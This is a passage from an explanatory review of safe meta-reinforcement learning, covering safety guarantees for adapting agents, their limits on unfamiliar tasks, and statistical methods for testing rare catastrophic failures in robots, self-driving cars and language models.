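Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $D(\pi^*, \pi_0)$ measures how far the starting policy is from the best safe one, and $c_{\max}$ is the largest reward or cost in one step. The numbers of states and actions are $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$. The first term is smaller when the starting policy is closer to the best safe one, so after each task the outer loop moves the starting policy towards the policies learned so far. It also adjusts the learning rate.

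In the simplest case, the agent finds out the best policy for each task once the task is over. The average violation over $T$ tasks is then at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{T} + D^{*2}}$$

where $D^{*2}$ is the average distance between the tasks' best policies and the best common starting point. The $\log T / T$ term shrinks as the agent sees more tasks, but $D^{*2}$ shrinks only if the tasks are alike. If they differ a lot, the agent needs more updates on each task, and halving the bound takes four times as many. A real agent has only approximate policies to learn from, which adds an error term and slows the improvement with $T$.

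The bound covers only the final policy for each task, so it doesn't count harm done during the $M$ updates. It also allows a task under budget to make up for one over budget, as in the ten-room example. The proof assumes the starting policy gives every action at least some minimum probability in every state. If that minimum is 1 percent, a robot that spends 100 steps beside a pit has at least a 63 percent chance of stepping into it.

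Khattar and colleagues tested their agent on fairly dissimilar tasks in Frozen Lake and Acrobot, a simulated two-jointed arm. The agent still gained reward faster and had fewer violations than agents that started from random weights or from an average of earlier policies. The researchers leave a version with zero violations to future work.

### Safety at every update

*Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming* (Cho and Sun, 2023) uses constrained policy optimisation in both loops of MAML. Cho and Sun argue that each outer update leaves the agent at least as good as before if it changes the agent's action probabilities only slightly. Their software could not handle this measure of change, so they limit the change in the weights instead, which they acknowledge can break the guarantee. In a driving test, their agent trained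 with 3 to 7 hazards and a budget of 10, then adapted to courses with 7 to 12 hazards and kept within a budget of 5. The other methods were unstable or failed.

Neither of these results ensures that the agent is safe while it is still adapting. Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, address this with SafeMeta, which failed to reduce violations when Moeini and colleagues compared it with SCARED. It begins with a policy that meets the cost limit on every task in the training distribution. On a new task, it replaces this policy with

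$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(f(s,a) + \frac{A(s,a) - u\,A_c(s,a)}{\eta}\right)$$

The starting policy's preference for action $a$ in state $s$ is $f(s,a)$. Compared with what the policy usually does, the action would bring extra reward $A$ and extra cost $A_c$. The weight on cost is $u$, and a larger $\eta$ makes the change to the policy smaller.

Suppose the starting policy gives two actions equal probability, and one of them would add 1 to the reward and 2 to the cost. With $\eta = 1$, the update raises that action's probability from 50 to 73 percent if the cost has no weight, and lowers it to 27 percent if the weight is 1. The formula gives the new policy directly, which saves computation. *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* reports up to 70 percent faster training and 50 percent faster testing.

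A policy is safe if its expected cost is within the limit. If the current policy is safe on the new task and the change to it is small enough, the next policy is also safe and earns at least as much reward. The agent starts with a safe policy, so every later policy is safe too.

This safety weakens the guarantee on reward. When the starting policy has to meet the limit strictly, the theorem compares the agent only with the best policy that stays below the limit by some margin. If designers instead let the starting policy exceed the limit by that margin, the comparison is with the best policy that meets the limit exactly, but the adapted policies may exceed the limit by the same amount. The margin depends on the task distribution and contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

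Xu and Zhu tested SafeMeta on three running or walking robots and three navigation tasks. They recorded the highest cost on any test task, which is a more demanding measure than the average. But Ni and Kamgarpour point out that the safety proof assumes the agent knows the new task. In practice, the agent has to estimate $A_c$ from episodes that may not include the catastrophe.

*SafeAdapt* (2026) guarantees that an agent stays safe on its original task while it adapts to a new one. It finds a region of weights around a safe policy where every policy is provably safe on the original task, then clips the weights back into this region after each update on the new task. This requires no knowledge of the new task's dangers, but the guarantee doesn't cover any that the original task lacked.

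### Starting with a policy that is safe everywhere

Ni and Kamgarpour avoid learning a new policy in the real world. Their agent chooses among policies that it prepared in a simulator.

In training, the algorithm draws many tasks and keeps a set of representatives, so that nearly every task is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one of them. The distance between two tasks is the largest difference between them in rewards, costs, starting conditions or the effects of actions. The algorithm prepares a near-optimal policy for each representative, and one cautious policy, $\pi_s$, that is safe for all of them. It also records how much reward and harm to expect from these policies. On the real task, it proceeds as follows:

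```
pick the prepared policy with the highest expected reward
set its weight w to 0
repeat:
    for one episode, follow the picked policy with probability w
        and the cautious policy otherwise
    if average reward or harm differs too much from the prediction:
        discard the picked policy, pick the next best, set w to 0
    otherwise, once there is enough evidence:
        raise w
```

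The agent therefore begins by using only the cautious policy. The results from this policy can already show that the real task doesn't match the representative task for which the algorithm prepared the selected policy.

The algorithm raises $w$ carefully. It scores safety as a discounted sum, which is positive when a policy is within its limit. With $\gamma = 0.9$, scores range from −10 to 10. If the cautious policy scores 1 and $\varepsilon$ is negligible, the first increase takes $w$ from 0 to

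$$w = \frac{1}{1 + 2/(1-\gamma)} = \frac{1}{21}$$

Even if the picked policy had the worst possible score, the mixture would score about 0.48 and count as safe. But the agent follows a single policy throughout each episode, so if the picked policy always led into a fatal pit, the agent would survive for about 21 episodes on average, even though the mixture met its constraint. The method is better suited to limiting minor damage than to avoiding dangers that the agent must never meet.

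Under the theorem's assumptions, every policy that the agent uses meets the constraint with high probability. Over $N$ real episodes, its total shortfall in reward is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathcal{C}N}}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\xi} + \frac{\varepsilon N}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\xi}$$

ignoring logarithms. $\mathcal{C}$ is the number of representatives needed to cover nearly all tasks, and $\xi$ is the margin by which some single policy can meet the constraint on every task. The first term grows more slowly than $N$, so its share per episode approaches zero. The second term remains because the prepared policies are only approximately right for the real task. Ni and Kamgarpour also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can find a safe, near-optimal policy with substantially less experience than theirs.

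The theorem requires the representatives to be very close to the real tasks:

$$(8L + 18)\,\varepsilon \le \xi, \qquad L = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, $L$ is 190, so $\varepsilon$ can be at most $\xi/1538$. If $\xi = 1$, the probability that an action leads to a given square may differ by no more than about 0.00065. If tasks differ in one number between 0 and 1, and the distance between two tasks is the difference in that number, about 769 representatives would cover the whole range. If tasks differ in ten such numbers, and the distance is the largest of the ten differences, covering the range would take about $7 \times 10^{28}$ representatives. Fewer are enough if most tasks fall in a small part of the range.

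The guarantee can also fail with a small probability, which matters when catastrophes are rare. It holds with probability at least $1 - 26\delta - 9\delta \ln \mathcal{C}$, where the designers choose $\delta$. If $\mathcal{C}$ is 100, a 99 percent guarantee requires a $\delta$ of about 0.00015. The algorithm starts by drawing $\ln^2(\delta)/\delta^2$ training tasks, here about 3.4 billion. Even then, if one task in 1,000 has a trap, the agent could fall into every trap and the 99 percent guarantee would still hold.

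Adaptation can also be slow. If $\delta$ is the same, the cautious policy scores 1, and the plan is for a million real episodes, the agent runs the cautious policy about 77,000 times before it first raises $w$.

The theorem does not apply to a budget of zero, because no policy can do less than zero harm and so none can stay below the limit by a margin. With a positive budget, a margin may exist, but the cautious policy must keep it on every task. In the dark room with hidden pits, standing still may be the only policy that keeps the margin on every task.

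Ni and Kamgarpour tested their algorithm in a seven-by-seven grid where the robot sometimes moves in a random direction. The best route is a shortcut between unsafe squares when there is little randomness, and a longer path around the edge when there is more. Only the amount of randomness varied between tasks, so a policy that was safe at the highest level was safe at all of them. Entering an unsafe square cost 10, and the limit on expected discounted cost was 1.5, so an agent could occasionally enter unsafe squares and still count as safe. On ten test tasks, the agent stayed within this limit throughout and had about half the regret of the best alternative.

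### The chance of never entering an unsafe state

Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, drop the budget and study the probability that the agent stays out of unsafe states forever. This probability depends on what the agent believes as well as where it is. For example, the robot might have to continue past a fork where exactly one of the two paths hides a pit.

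| Situation at the fork | Best chance of staying safe |
|---|---|
| The pit is equally likely to be on either path | 0.5 |
| A clue has made one path 99 percent safe | 0.99 |
| The odds are equal, but the robot can look for the pit first at no risk | 1 |

The robot is on the same square in all three cases. A safety estimate based only on its position would have to give them the same value. Li and colleagues therefore define safety over the *information state*, which combines the physical state $x$ with the belief $b$. In a safe state, the best chance of remaining safe is

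$$V(x, b) = \max_a \sum_o P(o \mid x, b, a)\,V(x', b')$$

and in an unsafe state it is zero. Here $o$ is what the agent observes after action $a$, $x'$ is its new state, and $b'$ is its belief after applying Bayes' rule to the observation. If the robot looks first, it has a 50 percent chance of seeing the pit on the left and a 50 percent chance of seeing it on the right. In both cases, it can then choose the other path with certainty, so the value of looking is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1$.

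This measure gives the agent a reason to inspect no matter how rare the danger is. In the ten-step example, where one task in 1,000 has a trap, gambling has a safety value of 0.999 and inspecting has a value of 1. An agent that maximises safety inspects even if inspecting earns less reward.

The formula is hard to use for learning because it has more than one solution. A network that gave every state a value of zero would satisfy it perfectly. Li and colleagues solve this problem with a discount factor $\gamma_h$. In a safe state, the value of an action becomes

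$$Q(x, b, a) = (1-\gamma_h) + \gamma_h \sum_o P(o \mid x, b, a)\,V(x', b')$$

The discounted value is the chance of staying safe if the episode ends after each step with probability $1-\gamma_h$. The new formula has exactly one solution, and each round of exact updates multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma_h$. For any fixed policy, the discounted value approaches the chance of staying safe forever as $\gamma_h$ approaches 1.

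The discounted version is also more useful when every step carries a small risk that the agent can't avoid. The chance of staying safe forever is then zero for every policy, so it can't be used to compare their safety. But the discounted version, like MESA's critic, can give very little weight to a distant disaster. With $\gamma_h = 0.99$, a fall that is certain to happen 500 steps from now still gives a safety value of 0.993.

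### From exact beliefs to a learned filter

Keeping exact beliefs is impractical for most robots, so Li and colleagues train an encoder to summarise the history. Their program, ISDAC, has one policy for earning reward within a safety constraint and another for safety alone. As in MESA, a learned safety critic is used to choose between them. The safety policy takes over when the estimated safety of a proposed action is below a threshold. The weights stay fixed during adaptation, and only the encoder's summary changes.

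ISDAC was tested with a half-cheetah in two sets of tasks. In one, it had to run either forwards or backwards without exceeding a speed of 6. In the other, it had to match an unknown target speed between 0 and 3 without exceeding 1.5. ISDAC had almost no violations in either set, and its return was competitive. PEARL, the ordinary meta-RL method on which ISDAC's encoder is based, had many violations. Adding a Lagrange multiplier to PEARL reduced the violations, but not to near zero. When the target speed was within the limit, ISDAC performed about as well as PEARL.

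The results show that the filter can enforce a speed limit, but not that it can handle uncertainty about danger. The limit was the same for every task in a set, and only the goal changed. A filter with access to the robot's speed could in principle have enforced the limit without any belief about the task. A better test would hide the limit, as SafeVelocity does, or move the danger from task to task. Li and colleagues also left out the three earlier methods that adapt by updating weights, because they could not get them to perform well with the same amount of experience.

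The theorems assume exact Bayesian updates, so they do not cover ISDAC's encoder. The encoder represents the task with a bell curve over a few hidden numbers. A bell curve has one peak, so it may describe two very different possibilities badly. The encoder is trained to help predict reward and safety, but nothing ensures that the curve's spread matches the agent's real uncertainty.

ISDAC also draws one sample from the bell curve at each step and gives the critic only that sample. Suppose the sample at the fork represents a task with the pit on the right. The critic may then rate the left path as almost perfectly safe, although the true chance that it is safe is 0.5. VariBAD avoids this particular problem by giving its policy the mean and spread of the belief.

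The threshold matters too. In the ten-step example, even a perfect critic with a threshold of 0.99 would allow the agent to gamble. When the filter intervenes, it doesn't check whether the replacement action passes the threshold. At a fork with equal odds and no chance to look, neither path would pass.

### Tasks outside the assumed set

Each theorem covers a particular set of tasks.

| Method | What the theorem limits | Tasks covered |
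|---|---|---|
| Khattar and colleagues | Average excess cost of the final policies | The series of tasks that the agent meets |
| Xu and Zhu | Expected cost of every adapted policy | Every task in the training distribution |
| *SafeAdapt* | Violations by every updated policy | The original task |
| Ni and Kamgarpour | Expected cost of every policy used | Nearly all tasks from the training distribution |
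| Li and colleagues | Chance of ever entering an unsafe state | Tasks to which the prior gives some probability |

Even an exact Bayesian agent can be certain and wrong about a task outside its training set. Suppose every training task had a pit on exactly one of the two paths. The robot looks left, sees a pit and concludes that the right path is safe with probability 1. If the real task has a pit on each path, the robot falls into the one on the right. More evidence of the same kind would not have helped, because the robot gave two pits a prior probability of zero, and Bayes' rule can't raise a prior of zero.

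Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm partly guards against this, since it discards any prepared policy whose results don't match the predictions. If a new floor surface made every policy somewhat worse, the agent might reject them all, which would reveal that something was wrong. But if the new danger were fatal and the agent had not yet met it, the results would match the predictions until the accident. Ni and Kamgarpour leave tasks from a different distribution to future work. Cohen and Hutter's bound does cover events that nobody thought of, but their agent needs a mentor and a far larger collection of possible worlds.

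To know the risk in real use, engineers therefore also need the chance that a real task falls outside the assumed set. Suppose a theorem guarantees safety with probability 99.9 percent on any task in its set, and 2 percent of real tasks are outside it. The overall chance of safety could be as low as $0.98 \times 0.999$, or about 97.9 percent. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from tasks outside the set, and engineers have to estimate how common those are from what they know about where the agent will work.

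## How can anyone tell that such an agent is safe?

A theorem applies only to tasks that meet its assumptions, so engineers also have to test the trained agent. The simplest test is to run it on many randomly drawn tasks and count the catastrophes. When catastrophes are rare, the count is usually zero, which is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

### What a clean record proves

If each trial ends in catastrophe with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent trials are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. At 95 percent confidence, the highest rate that is still plausible is the one that would give a clean record 5 percent of the time:

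$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Drug-safety researchers apply it to side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. Engineers need about 300,000 trials without a catastrophe to rule out a catastrophe rate above 1 in 100,000.

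| True rate of catastrophe | Chance that 10,000 trials are all clean | Clean trials needed to rule out a higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | under 0.01% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 3 million |

If one catastrophe occurs in 300,000 trials, the upper limit rises to about 1 in 63,000. If engineers then retrain the agent to fix the fault, they have to start counting again, because the retrained agent is a different agent.

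Most of the experiments in earlier sections were far smaller because they measured average costs. Ni and Kamgarpour used ten test tasks, and ten tasks without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 percent. Kwon and colleagues tested Q-Barrier on 100 tasks, which would rule out only failure rates above about 3 percent, even if no task failed.

The rule also assumes that the trials come from the distribution the agent will encounter in use, and that the test would detect a catastrophe if one happened. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If the test's cost function leaves out electrified floor tiles, a trial in which the robot steps on one counts as safe.

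### Testing an agent that learns during the test

Greenberg and colleagues point out that the episodes of one trial are not independent, because the agent remembers the earlier ones. Engineers therefore have to sample whole trials. Suppose a robot completes 6,000 trials of 50 episodes each without a catastrophe. That makes 300,000 episodes, and if a catastrophe would have ended the trial, the average catastrophe rate per episode is below about 1 in 100,000. But only 6,000 of those were first episodes, so the rate in first episodes, which is the risk a newly deployed robot faces first, could still be as high as 1 in 2,000.

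Later episodes can also be more dangerous than earlier ones. The point robot that Kwon and colleagues tested incurred more than six times as much cost in episode 100 as in episode 20. Test trials therefore have to run as long as real ones, with separate results for each episode. Engineers can't skip to episode 100 by starting the agent there with an empty memory, because its behaviour in that episode depends on the previous 99.

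A clean safety record is also evidence about only the network that produced it, because Lange and Sprekeler's networks could treat an unknown option in opposite ways after the same training.

### Searching for failures

Most random tests are wasted on tasks the agent handles easily, so Uesato and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, looked for difficult ones. A strong agent fails too rarely to provide many examples, so they used failures from weaker, related agents to train a program to predict which starting conditions lead to failure. They then tested the strong agent on the conditions with the highest predicted risk.

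One agent, a simulated humanoid, failed about once in 110,000 episodes. A random test of 10,000 episodes would have had a 91 percent chance of finding no failures. The search needed 198 times fewer episodes than random testing to find failures in simulated driving, and 3,100 times fewer with the humanoid.

Finding a failure doesn't show how common it is. To estimate the rate, engineers can draw dangerous tasks more often than they occur in use and then correct for this, a technique called *importance sampling*:

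$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(M_i)}{q(M_i)}\,F_i$$

Here $P(M_i)$ is the probability of task $M_i$ in use, $q(M_i)$ is its probability in the test, and $F_i$ is 1 if the agent fails and 0 otherwise. Suppose one room in 10,000 has a pit beside the starting square, but half the rooms in the test do. In 1,000 trials, the robot meets about 500 such pits and falls into 50. Each fall counts as $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$ of a failure, so the estimated rate is $50 \times 0.0002/1{,}000$, or 1 in 100,000. Measuring that rate to within 30 percent at 90 percent confidence takes about 30 failures, so random testing would need about 3 million trials.

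*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applied the technique to self-driving cars. The researchers trained the surrounding cars to make a hostile move at selected moments and to drive normally otherwise. On a simulated highway, the car under test crashed about once in 310 tests, compared with once in 6.3 million in ordinary traffic. After the correction, the two kinds of test gave matching crash rates. Measuring the rate to within 30 percent took about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million. With a real car surrounded by virtual traffic, it took 156 tests on one track and 117 on another, instead of more than 20 million.

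In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers turn this into a proposal for independent safety testing. It combines a kind of driving test on specific skills with a run in hostile traffic, whose results are corrected to estimate the crash rate in ordinary traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for Autoware, an open-source driving system. In simulation, Autoware passed the tests for 6 of 14 skills, and its estimated crash rate in ordinary traffic was about one per 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times that of an average human driver. The tests also revealed that it stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault its developers then fixed.

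For language models, the danger may lie in the model's own random choices, since the same prompt can produce a million harmless answers and then a disastrous one. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate the rate of a rare output by altering a copy of the model to produce it more often, then correcting for the change. They tested this on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For a group of events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. The estimates are still rough. With 128 samples from a small model, 95 percent of estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true rate, so if the estimate is 1 in 100 million, the true rate could be 1 in 6 million. The models had at most about 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the method takes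 a great deal of sampling.

### What a search can miss

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average only if the test can draw every task in which the agent might fail. In practice, it also has to draw each of them often enough. Suppose another 1 in 10,000 rooms has a smooth-edged pit, which the robot always falls into, but the test draws such rooms only once in a million. A run of 1,000 tests will almost certainly contain none, so the estimate stays at 1 in 100,000, while the true rate is eleven times higher. If the run does include one such room, the fall counts as 100 failures and the estimate jumps to about 10 percent.

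Yang and colleagues call this problem *under-coverage*. Feng and colleagues had a similar problem when one way of training the hostile traffic produced more and more crashes but underestimated the crash rate. Long trials make the problem worse if the test alters what happens at every step, because the correction is then a product with one factor per step. A full trial in SafeDarkRoom lasts 1,500 steps, so if each factor is 1 percent too large, the product is about 3 million times too large.

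Another weakness of a search that learns from weaker agents, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge, is that it helps little if those agents fail for reasons unrelated to the final agent's failures. This is a particular concern for agents that adapt, because a version that hasn't yet learned to adapt can't provide examples of adaptation going wrong. An early version of the robot may fall into pits because it ignores draughts, while the finished robot may fall only in the fortieth episode, after a long run of safe squares has made it less cautious.

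An agent's training records can be wrong about how the finished agent will behave. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reran 4,547 parking tasks from an agent's training records with the finished agent. It passed 71 tasks that were recorded as failures and failed 20 that were recorded as passes. Those 20 matter more for safety, because a search based on the records might never try them. The paper's method learns a model of how whole episodes unfold and uses it to predict the outcome of each candidate test before running it. The method found 22 to 79 percent more new failures than the best earlier methods in parking, humanoid and driving tests, but it also learns from the training records.

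Engineers also cannot rely on testing only the tasks that look hard. *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* describes agents that navigated mazes as well as people on average, yet failed to find the goal in some surprisingly simple ones. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends trying the most difficult tasks first and, if those reveal no failures, spreading tests evenly across all possible tasks. But spreading tests evenly works poorly when tasks vary in many ways, because the tests end up far apart.

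All these methods also depend on the simulator. Liu and colleagues adjusted theirs until its simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real rate of 3.00. That is good evidence that the simulator is realistic for ordinary traffic, but Feng and colleagues varied only the other vehicles and the shape of the road, not the weather. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) adds that rare-event simulation often relies on simplified models, which can make the tests less realistic. Like oversampling in training, a search can't produce a danger that the simulator leaves out.

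### What current benchmarks measure

The tests that Moeini and colleagues designed for in-context agents count small, frequent harms that the agent survives and learns from. Such a count can rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose one robot scratches an obstacle in every episode of a 50-episode trial, and another touches nothing in 999 trials but is destroyed by a single collision in the next. If every contact counts equally, the first robot's average harm per trial is 50,000 times higher, even though only the second has failed by Christiano's standard.

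"New" tasks in these benchmarks also tend to contain familiar things in new places. Moeini and colleagues criticise earlier tests for this. If the goals in training lie only on the black squares of a chessboard, an agent can reach a goal on a white square by combining routes it already knows. Their own tests, which move obstacles from the centre to the edges, are harder, but they still use a kind of hazard that the agent met in training.

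Other experiments come closer, but no experiment described so far has a danger that is rare, ends the trial, and belongs to a kind that training left out. Falls from the slippery bridge in Khazad Dum were rare, but the agent could practise them. The traps in Cohen and colleagues' grid were permanent, but they filled about a fifth of the squares. The self-driving tests measure crashes that are rare and serious, but the car isn't learning a new task as it drives.

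### A test that would address the problem

Such a test could use dark rooms with many kinds of danger, such as pits, live tiles, hot plates and lift shafts. Touching one would end the trial, so the agent would have no later episode in which to apply what it had learned. Some dangers would share a warning sign, such as the draught from both a pit and a lift shaft. Others would have their own sign, such as a hum, and a few would have none. The dangers with no sign would show how much of an agent's success comes from refusing to move.

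Researchers would leave entire kinds of danger out of training and repeat the experiment with different kinds left out. They would also vary how often the remaining dangers appear, from one room in ten to none, and train several agents from different starting weights at each frequency.

Varying the frequency of traps would also help to explain why agents fail. In the ten-step example with a penalty of 5,000, inspecting is worthwhile if at least one task in about 2,500 has a trap. If agents stop inspecting when one task in 100 still has a trap, training has failed to find the best policy. If they stop near one in 2,500, training has worked and the failures come from the objective.

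In the test rooms, the agent would meet unfamiliar dangers and equally unfamiliar harmless objects, such as a rug that covers the shortest route. Researchers would report three results:

- **First-contact catastrophes:** how often the agent's first encounter with a new kind of danger ends in disaster.
- **Return given up:** how much less it earns in safe rooms than an agent trained without dangers.
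- **Needless avoidance:** how often it avoids a harmless new object that would have been useful.

A robot would do perfectly on the first measure and terribly on the other two if it stood still, and the reverse if it ignored novelty.

The driving tests show that researchers can measure needless caution. Liu and colleagues graded each response on a scale from aggressive to ultra-conservative. Autoware passed the test in which another car cuts in, but it over-reacted in 81 percent of cases. Liu and colleagues warn that excessive braking can itself cause a crash if the driver behind doesn't expect it.

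Because the test forces the agent to meet new dangers, it needs far fewer trials. If the agent got through 300 first encounters without a catastrophe, researchers could put its failure rate below about 1 percent per encounter. If a robot meets a new danger in 1 in 1,000 real tasks, it would then cause a catastrophe in fewer than about 1 in 100,000 tasks. But the 1-in-1,000 figure has to come from knowledge of the real world, and the 300 encounters must be independent.

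That second condition is hard to meet. Thirty encounters with each of ten new dangers provide good evidence about those ten, but much less about an eleventh. Even if the agent handled all ten perfectly, it could still fail on up to 26 percent of other kinds of danger, and this assumes that the ten are a fair sample of the dangers in the world. Developers would also tune their agents to the test, after which its dangers would no longer be new. An outside group would therefore have to keep the held-out dangers secret and replace them regularly.
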